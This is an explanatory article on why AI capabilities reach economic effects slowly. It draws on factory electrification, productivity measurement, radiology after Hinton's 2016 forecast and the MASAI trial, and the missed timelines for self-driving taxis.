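# Deployment friction and integration costs in forecasts of AI's effects

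## What stands between an AI capability and its effect

Deployment friction is anything that delays or reduces the effect of a capability that already exists. In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), a capability is what a system can do under test conditions, such as passing a professional examination or reading a medical scan. An effect is what changes once people use the system, such as the price of a service, the number of people in an occupation, or the output of a country. Forecasters usually know far more about capabilities than about effects, because tests produce results in days while economic effects take years to appear. They may therefore be tempted to infer effects directly from test results.

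Before an AI capability has an effect, somebody has to turn it into a product that works every day, fit the product to existing software, equipment and rules, get people to use it, and rearrange their work so that the hours saved go somewhere useful. Meanwhile, a competitor or an enemy may act to cancel the gain. Forecasts that skip these steps tend to predict effects that are too early or too large. But a forecaster thinking of how slowly earlier technologies spread can also expect delays that never come.

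### From a test result to a changed workplace

Scholars of technology have long separated invention (a new method), innovation (a useful product that relies on the method) and diffusion (the spread of the product through firms, households or armed forces, both in how many adopt it and in how deeply they use it). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this division to AI. A reviewer of their work for the online law journal Jotwell gives a legal example. Training a new large language model is invention, building a better research tool for lawyers on top of it is innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms in general adopt the tool. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) further divides diffusion into learning by individual users, which is slow but fairly predictable, and changes in organisations and laws, which often require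 many parties to act together and are much more uncertain.

The legal tool illustrates the whole path, which begins when a model passes the bar exam. Narayanan points out in the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so the score doesn't show whether the model is useful to them. A product also has to be reliable, which here means not citing made-up cases. The firm then has to connect the tool to its document store and satisfy itself that client information will stay confidential. Its lawyers have to try the tool and learn when to trust it. Even if research that used to take two days then takes an afternoon, the firm still has to decide what its junior staff will do instead and how to bill clients who used to pay by the hour. Cheaper legal work would appear in the data only after all these steps.

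Narayanan matches each stage with its own kind of evidence: benchmarks measure methods, experiments test how much products help their users, surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the final adaptation. Someone who cites a benchmark to support a claim about employment has skipped the evidence from the other three stages.

Surveys can also mislead if they count the people who have access to a tool rather than what those people do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. An adoption lag (the time between a capability becoming available and its use by a given share of possible users) therefore means little without a stated share and kind of use. Here the lag was close to zero for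 access but at least most of a year for daily use by 1% of users. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 product choose the mode automatically, so users no longer had to, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

### Four kinds of friction

Integration is the work of fitting an AI system to the tools and practices already in place. Its cost is the money, time and staff this takes, including the labour of checking the system's output. For instance, OpenAI engineers work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about applying pesticide. This work would presumably be unnecessary if access to the model were enough.

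Logistics means getting physical things to where they are used. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) found that among North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, factories within 30 km of a hydropower plant were more likely to run on electricity than those more than 70 km away. Between 30 and 70 km, being closer made no difference. The power lines did not reach factories 50 km away, though electric motors would have worked just as well there.

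Organisational adoption covers everything that has to change in people's habits, jobs and procedures. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a software company. More than 54% of the workers had bypassed the AI tools their employer provided in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand.

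The remaining kind is adversary response, the changes an opponent makes to reduce the effect of a new capability. It is most obvious in war and computer security, but it also happens in court. If one side in a lawsuit becomes able to draft twice as many motions, the other side drafts twice as many replies, and the case ends no sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor name legal services and scientific research as fields where competition turns productivity gains into arms races of this sort.

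Whether friction is one-off or recurring matters a great deal for a forecast, because one-off friction delays an effect while recurring friction permanently reduces it. Connecting a tool to a database and training the staff are mostly one-off, though a new version of the tool may force a firm to redo part of the work. Checking recurs with every task. Adversary response usually recurs too, because an opponent who has adapted once can adapt again.

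Better AI would reduce some kinds of friction but not others. A more reliable model needs less checking, and a model that writes software well can do some of its own integration. But improving a model doesn't repeal a law or weaken an opponent who has the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case for slow effects on such external barriers. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. They also observe that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, without relieving the actual bottleneck, which growth economists call a weak link.

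One objection is that as AI systems take over more of the integration work, the share of friction that better AI cannot reduce will shrink, so today's share is a poor guide to the share in five years. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, about how much of the friction better AI can reduce. Economists also dispute whether friction explains the small effects measured so far.

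### The sum for one firm

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

Net effect = (value of the affected tasks × share of users adopting × saving per task) − one-off integration cost − recurring checking cost

A hypothetical insurer spends 10 million dollars a year on writing claim reports (all figures here are invented). In tests, an AI tool halves the cost of a report. Connecting the tool to the claims system and training staff costs 2 million in the first year and another 0.8 million in the second, when the firm rewrites its procedures. Somebody also has to read every draft, which costs 20% of what the report would have cost without the tool. The share of staff using the tool is 20% in the first year, 40% in the second and 70% in the third.

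| Millions of dollars, invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of affected tasks | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Share of users adopting | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Saving per task before checking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gross saving | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| One-off integration cost | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Checking cost | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Net effect | −1.4 | +0.4 | +2.1 |

The tool is equally capable in year one, when the firm loses 1.4 million, and in year three, when it gains 2.1 million. The firm's cumulative result turns positive only in year three. A better model would not have prevented the first-year loss. Even if the tool had written reports for nothing, a saving of 100%, the gross saving would have been 2 million against costs of 2.4 million. In year three, the same improvement would add 3.5 million. If checking cost 50% of the old price of a report instead of 20%,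 the tool would not pay for itself at any level of adoption.

The multiplication also works for a country. Narayanan cites a figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI and an estimate that they use it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of work hours gives a saving of a quarter on each affected hour. The national gain is small despite this large saving because people use generative AI for so few of their work hours.

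The formula is crude. It counts an hour saved as an hour's wages gained, which is true only if the firm finds a use for that hour, and it omits products that nobody could make before. It also assumes that tasks stay the same, although most of the gain in the best-studied historical case came from changing them.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, responded that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

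The delay was long. Edison opened central generating stations in 1881. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, puts electric motors at less than 0.5% of the mechanical horsepower in American manufacturing at the end of that decade, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. The share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

Early electric motors did little because they went into factories built around steam. One large steam engine drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts. An article at the History News Network describes factories rising several floors high around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. Machines stood where the shafts could reach them, so materials often travelled back and forth between stages of production. An owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric one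 and changed nothing else saved some energy. But the historian Warren Devine estimated that energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of total production costs, so the value of the affected task in the formula was tiny. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), he judged the energy savings less important than the extra output that industry eventually got from the same capital and labour.

That extra output came from a different arrangement. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes two steps. Under "group drive", which remained popular until the 1920s, each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines, and owners often just added the motors to their existing equipment. Under "unit drive", every machine had its own motor, so factories no longer needed the shafts or the heavy walls that supported them. Factories could spread out on a single floor, with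 machines placed in the order of the work, and managers could alter one department without stopping the others. A 1934 estimate put the handling of materials at over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, so it offered far more room for savings than coal did.

According to David and Wright, owners waited mostly because scrapping a steam factory that still worked did not pay, however good the new design was. Power from regional utilities also became much cheaper in real terms only after 1914–1917, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new buildings. When the change came, growth in American manufacturing's total factor productivity (output relative to capital and labour combined) rose from less than 1% a year, where it had been for some three decades, to more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

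David and Wright used totals for whole industries, which cannot show what happened inside a given factory. Damron's data on North Carolina cotton mills partly can. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron compared each mill with its own past and found that electrifying raised labour productivity by 10% and total factor productivity by 9% relative to mills that did not electrify. Added machinery and horsepower explained little of this, so he infers that the mills had rearranged their work, though he had no floor plans to prove it. Mills that ran on electricity alone also had a much larger productivity advantage than those that mixed it with steam or water, but this evidence is weaker because it compares different mills.

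The evidence supports David's story but corrects the popular version of it, because existing mills did make worthwhile gains and not every owner needed a new building. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same premises after it electrified. Damron's results also add reasons for delay that have little to do with layout. Mills with water power, whose owners had sunk money into it, switched less readily than mills with steam. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or sole owners, mainly because they had more capital.

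Electrification coincided with changes in the labour market in the 1920s. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before, and employers had new reasons to use labour well. David and Wright attribute the surge in manufacturing productivity to the combination of the two. Damron cites earlier estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929.

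### The productivity J-curve

Factory redesign is an example of complementary investment, the spending on training, data, new procedures and equipment that a technology needs to yield much. Official statistics omit much of this spending, and *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how the omission predictably distorts measured productivity.

Statisticians do not observe productivity directly. They calculate its growth as whatever is left of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

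Productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of output × capital growth) − (labour's share of output × labour growth)

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm buys a new technology and assigns ten of the workers to develop procedures for using it. Measured output falls to 90 while the wage bill stays the same, so productivity seems to have dropped by 10%. But the firm has also produced a set of procedures, which its accounts don't record. If they are worth ten units, total output hasn't fallen. Later the ten workers return to production and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity is now 22% above its low point, which overstates the improvement because part of the extra output is a return on procedures that were never counted as capital. Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. It disappears in the long run, once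 both the unmeasured investment and the unmeasured capital stock have stabilized.

Training, procedures and similar assets are hard to value because nobody records them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate their value from share prices. If the stock market values a firm at more than the cost of replacing its visible assets, and the gap grows with the firm's spending on computers, they attribute part of the gap to these unrecorded assets. On this basis, they put the level of American productivity 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mostly because of software. They estimated that the effect of AI at that time was small but growing.

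The method explicitly assumes that share prices are right, so in a bubble it would count investors' hopes as capital. The J-curve is also hard to use in a forecast, because it predicts weak productivity figures in a technology's early years, and a disappointing technology would produce the same figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this rival explanation. Telling the two apart requires evidence that firms are making the complementary investments.

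### How long did computers take?

In a July 2026 research note, which Lichtenberg reported, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated how long computers took to raise productivity. Comparing industries, she found a modest drag for the first four years, no statistically significant gain until after the eighth, and a peak effect of about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of complementary investment in software, data systems and reorganisation. Spending on reorganisation did not pick up until the mid-1990s, more than a decade after the personal computer went on sale in 1981, and the industries that spent most on redesigning work gained most. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to 1981, the gains from AI would arrive around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034.

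A lot depends on that "if", because even for computers there is more than one lag to choose from. Twelve years from 1981 is 1993, yet the boom in the national figures came only in the late 1990s. Counting from the mainframes of the 1950s gives a lag of about forty years, the same as for electricity. The pace of diffusion depends just as much on the comparison chosen. David noted that electricity took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of mechanical drive in manufacturing, while computers covered the same range, as a share of the services of business equipment, in 18. But when he compared computers with the motors that drove individual machines and tools, the two growth rates were almost identical, at about 26% a year.

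The causes of delay differ from case to case. Electrification depended on cheap power and on old buildings wearing out, while computers depended on falling chip prices and on enough people joining the internet. AI reaches most of its users through devices and networks they already have, which removes one of the slowest steps. Peng finds that spending on AI hardware is rising faster than computer spending did at the same stage, but that spending on reorganisation seems to be moving more slowly, though official statistics may miss some of it. The faster hardware spending could shorten the delay and the slower reorganisation could lengthen it, and the history of computers gives no way to tell which effect will be larger. David (1989) warned that his own comparison between the computer and the dynamo would have many limitations if taken very literally.

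The reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate, is also biased toward successes. Electricity and computers are famous because they paid off. David stressed that such a transition does not guarantee a gain, and that firms can spend years on arrangements they later abandon. Technologies that never paid off have no lag to measure, so an average over the famous cases shows only how long the payoff takes when there is one.

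## Radiology after the 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Their work looks easy to automate with AI, because the images are already digital and much of the job is recognising patterns. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He gave his forecast ten years at most, a period that ended in November 2026.

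### What Hinton predicted

Hinton made the forecast because he expected deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, to outperform radiologists. According to the AI podcast Data Skeptic, he called it "completely obvious" that this would happen in five years, then added that it might be ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody objected, including the two other leading AI researchers on stage with Hinton, and says he found the argument compelling himself.

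In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He went further in June 2026, calling it "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had overlooked that cheaper reading would lead to more scans, and had taken his idea of the job from a former student, a doctor who didn't particularly like people and did nothing but interpret scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but said he didn't know for sure whether there would then be fewer radiologists.

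In that interview, Hinton said he had predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. This is a stronger claim than the one he made in 2016, because software can outperform radiologists long before hospitals stop asking them to read scans.

### Ten years later

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026)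 cites official projections that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

These figures rule out a collapse, but they don't show how many radiologists there would have been without AI. The number of training places also limits how fast the profession can grow, so high pay and long vacancies partly reflect a restricted supply. Some reports of shortages concern a different occupation. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a San Francisco Bay Area shortage of 600 technologists, who take the images but do not interpret them.

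Meanwhile, many products reached the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 entries on its list of AI-enabled medical devices in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). RT Medical counts 1,164 radiology devices up to the end of March 2026, and Innolitics counts 59 more from April to June, for a total of 1,223.

FDA clearance is weak evidence that a product helps patients. Nearly all these devices were cleared through a route that only requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers checked 1,357 cleared AI devices and found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

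### Why the products did not replace radiologists

The number of products overstates how much of radiologists' work they cover. Most look for one condition in one type of image, such as nodules in a CT scan of the lungs. Mousa explains that to cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs and know which question to use each one for. About 60% of the products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American imaging.

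The programs also perform worse outside the hospital that supplied their training data. Mousa reports performance drops of as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may use slightly different equipment or record their data differently. Among products from 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist described a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding. A careful hospital therefore has to retest or retrain each product on its own scans, and every new site has to repeat this integration work.

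Success in controlled tests with real doctors does not guarantee a benefit in practice either. In the 1990s, trials suggested that early software helped radiologists find breast cancer by marking suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began to pay for its use in 2001. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, doctors at the seven clinics with the software ordered 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. One reason may be that doctors took the absence of a mark as reassurance. In a 2004 experiment, readers using the software caught barely half of the malignant tumours, while a separate group reading the same films without it caught 68%. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. Friction was low and the software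 spread quickly, but the benefit suggested by the trials did not appear.

Rules on approval, liability and payment keep a doctor involved even where the software is good. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor, and a company that retrains its model needs a new approval. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Gans regards this as a real risk, not merely a regulatory obstacle. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software read alone would lose income and perhaps its malpractice cover. These obstacles can be overcome for a narrow task. The FDA has allowed IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs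 of the eye for damage from diabetes, to work without a doctor, and its maker accepts liability if the clinic follows the instructions.

Reading scans is also only part of the job. A study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. The study is old, and radiologists who work remotely probably spend more of their day reading scans.

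Reading images makes up 36% of radiologists' work, so if AI did all of it and everything else stayed the same, the same number of patients would need 36% fewer radiologists. The number of cases would have to rise by 56% to keep everyone employed (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Radiologists' other duties would therefore keep the occupation from disappearing, but its size would still depend on demand.

Demand for scans rose after earlier gains in speed. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, and a study at Vancouver General Hospital found that radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. The number of scans per insured American grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as faster results made scans useful in more situations. Whole-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became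 common.

It is less clear that AI has had the same effect. Radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Americans were also getting older and more of them had health insurance. Only about half of American radiologists use AI, so it probably doesn't explain most of the growth.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' workload comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and MASAI tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

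*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to display these marks only after their own reading, and to call back women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

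The outcomes in the table include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

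| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with no significant increase in false alarms. The trial established that its main outcome, the interval cancer rate, was not worse with AI by more than the 20% margin set in advance. Some news coverage reported a 12% reduction in this rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

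The clinics saved readings because they changed the workflow. If they had given the program to both radiologists and kept double reading, they would have saved none, however accurate the program was. A screening programme that already uses a single reader therefore cannot expect this saving. The extra cancers detected are harder to explain, because no group in the trial had AI with two readers for every mammogram. Better software, the risk scores and the new division of work may all have contributed.

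The trial used one AI system and one make of scanner in one country, and its 16 radiologists were mostly very experienced. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. It also did not test replacement, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers, quoted in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), says that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

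### Which parts of the forecast were wrong

Hinton's technical prediction has come true for many narrow tasks, but it did not come true on time for reading scans in general. By 2017 the CheXNet model could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. A post in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a strict test of the prediction: deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, ignoring any legal requirement for a doctor. Existing products do not pass this test because they cover a minority of scans and lose accuracy at new hospitals.

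Inferring the loss of radiologists' jobs from a forecast about reading images was a separate mistake, and better knowledge of their work could have prevented it at the time. In their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors discussed Hinton's remark and listed roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures and overruling the software. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles.

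Timing mattered most for Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, because someone choosing a career needs to know when a job will shrink as well as whether it will. Radiologists often spend five or six years in residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have finished in about 2021 or 2022, when radiologists were in short supply and their pay was rising. If hospitals had followed the advice, the shortage would now be worse.

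Gans infers that people should worry less about other jobs because radiologists, an obvious target for AI, have kept theirs. This seems too strong. Radiologists have licences, and public insurers insist on paying for their judgement. Many other occupations lack such protection but have equally high exposure, meaning the share of tasks that AI could technically perform or speed up.

### Early or wrong?

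Some hospital executives think the forecast was merely early. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim from David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, that AI is right 99.97% of the time when a low-risk patient's scan is essentially negative. Taken literally, this figure doesn't measure how often AI misses disease, because a program that called every scan negative would be right about all the negative ones.

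Newer general models strengthen the argument because they could replace dozens of separate products. In November 2026 the FDA granted a "breakthrough" designation to software that drafts radiology reports with a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not permit sales. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on testing the competence of generative AI devices in a way loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and assessed. Such testing could eventually make it possible to approve software with a much wider scope.

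Requiring a doctor may itself come to limit accuracy. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians diagnosing written cases scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The cases were not scans, and real patients are messier than written summaries, but the physicians evidently gained little from a model that outperformed them. But Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. If so, hospitals need to keep teaching doctors to read scans even after AI does most of the reading.

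The 2016 forecast could still prove to have been early, rather than wrong, about jobs. If reading still takes up the same share of radiologists' time as in 2012, and AI took over all of it tomorrow with the rules allowing it, caseloads would need to grow by 56% before hospitals needed as many radiologists as they have now. At the 2018 to 2025 growth rate, that would take about 14 years.

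## Self-driving cars and the missed dates for driverless travel

Forecasts of self-driving cars had dozens of authors and deadlines, unlike Hinton's radiology forecast, which had one of each. Many came from the companies building the cars. They are easy to check because they usually named a year. The clearest cases concern robotaxis, which are taxis without a human driver, because it is easy to tell whether a company sells rides with nobody at the wheel.

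### Five forecasts and the position in late 2026

| Forecaster and date | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals would carry ride-hailing passengers in 2021 | Ford never launched it, and its partner Argo AI closed in October 2022 |
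| Rodney Brooks, roboticist, January 2018 | No driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area, before 2032 | Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, built in the first two years of production, could make a million trips a day | In November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 cars and made somewhat more than 70,000 trips a day |
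| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, April 2019 | Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the car |

Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports a recall of every vehicle in its fleet. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, and in November the company was still saying "over half a million". Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Most of the cars are in a few places. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200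 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver.

Amazon's Zoox, an American rival of Waymo, began carrying passengers in Las Vegas in 2025 in a vehicle without a driver's seat. The Chinese operators are closer to Waymo's size. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai had nearly 1,000 robotaxis in late November.

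The plan Waymo announced in 2018 overestimated both the number of cars and the trips each would make. It called for a million trips a day from 20,000 cars, or 50 per car. Half a million rides a week from 4,488 cars is 16 per car per day, or 22 if the true figure is 700,000 rides a week, the top of the likely range given by the forecasting site FutureSearch.

Brooks erred in the other direction, with a date eight years too late. Passengers in San Francisco can already buy the kind of ride he described, though one could defend his date because Waymo's cars still sometimes need human help.

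### From a demonstration to a service

In October 2015 Google sent Steve Mahan, who is blind, on a ride through Austin with nobody else in the car. Waymo did not open a service in Austin until 2025. The ten years between were useful, because one successful ride is very weak evidence about safety. Suppose a car has an injury crash once every 10,000 miles. It would have a 99.9% chance of finishing a 10-mile demonstration without one, and a 90% chance of finishing a hundred such demonstrations without one. But human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so this car would have them more than 25 times as often.

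The two rates differ mostly because of rare situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists several that Waymo's cars have handled badly. They drove into flooded streets in Georgia and Texas, passed school buses that had their stop arms out, and failed to recognise closed ramps. A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week meets such situations all the time, while a person might meet one once a year.

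Engineers could not test all this in a laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's cars, which took two decades to develop, with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Chess has complete rules, so a computer can generate as many games as training requires. Engineers had to test each improvement to a car painstakingly on real roads, and those trials supplied the data for the next improvement.

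Even a car that drives perfectly does only part of a taxi driver's job, which also includes cleaning and refueling the car, noticing forgotten phones and knowing where to wait. Waymo needs depots, chargers and staff for these tasks in every city, and it must first map the streets. Getting from a map to paid rides can take just a few months, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, but much longer where a city or state has no rules on robotaxis. In California, the company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to drive and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides.

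Some of these costs recur with every mile. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in the commission's data that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Waymo's cars also stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times that quarter, or about once every 200 miles, so that a person at a screen could look at a situation the car couldn't resolve and give it more information. This cost is similar to the hypothetical insurer's cost of checking every report. The rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so for now the amount of remote assistance grows with the fleet.

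Remote assistance can also fall short when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a fire at a substation blacked out much of San Francisco, including the traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many froze and requested help, and the remote staff could not keep up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Unlike human drivers, who make mistakes more or less independently, thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake on the same evening, and an average failure rate does not measure that risk.

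### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Regulators tolerate very few deaths per mile, and this makes safety hard to prove. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much test driving a proof would take. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. The tester wants n to be so large that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

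(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999999891) = −2.9957 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles on their own between 2009 and 2015.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the same standard requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a fleet is safer than human drivers would take 5 billion miles if it is truly 20% safer, or 11 billion if the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries.

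The website Driverless Future objected that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths are not independent. Counting crashes changes the requirement to 291 million miles, which is too small a difference to affect the conclusion.

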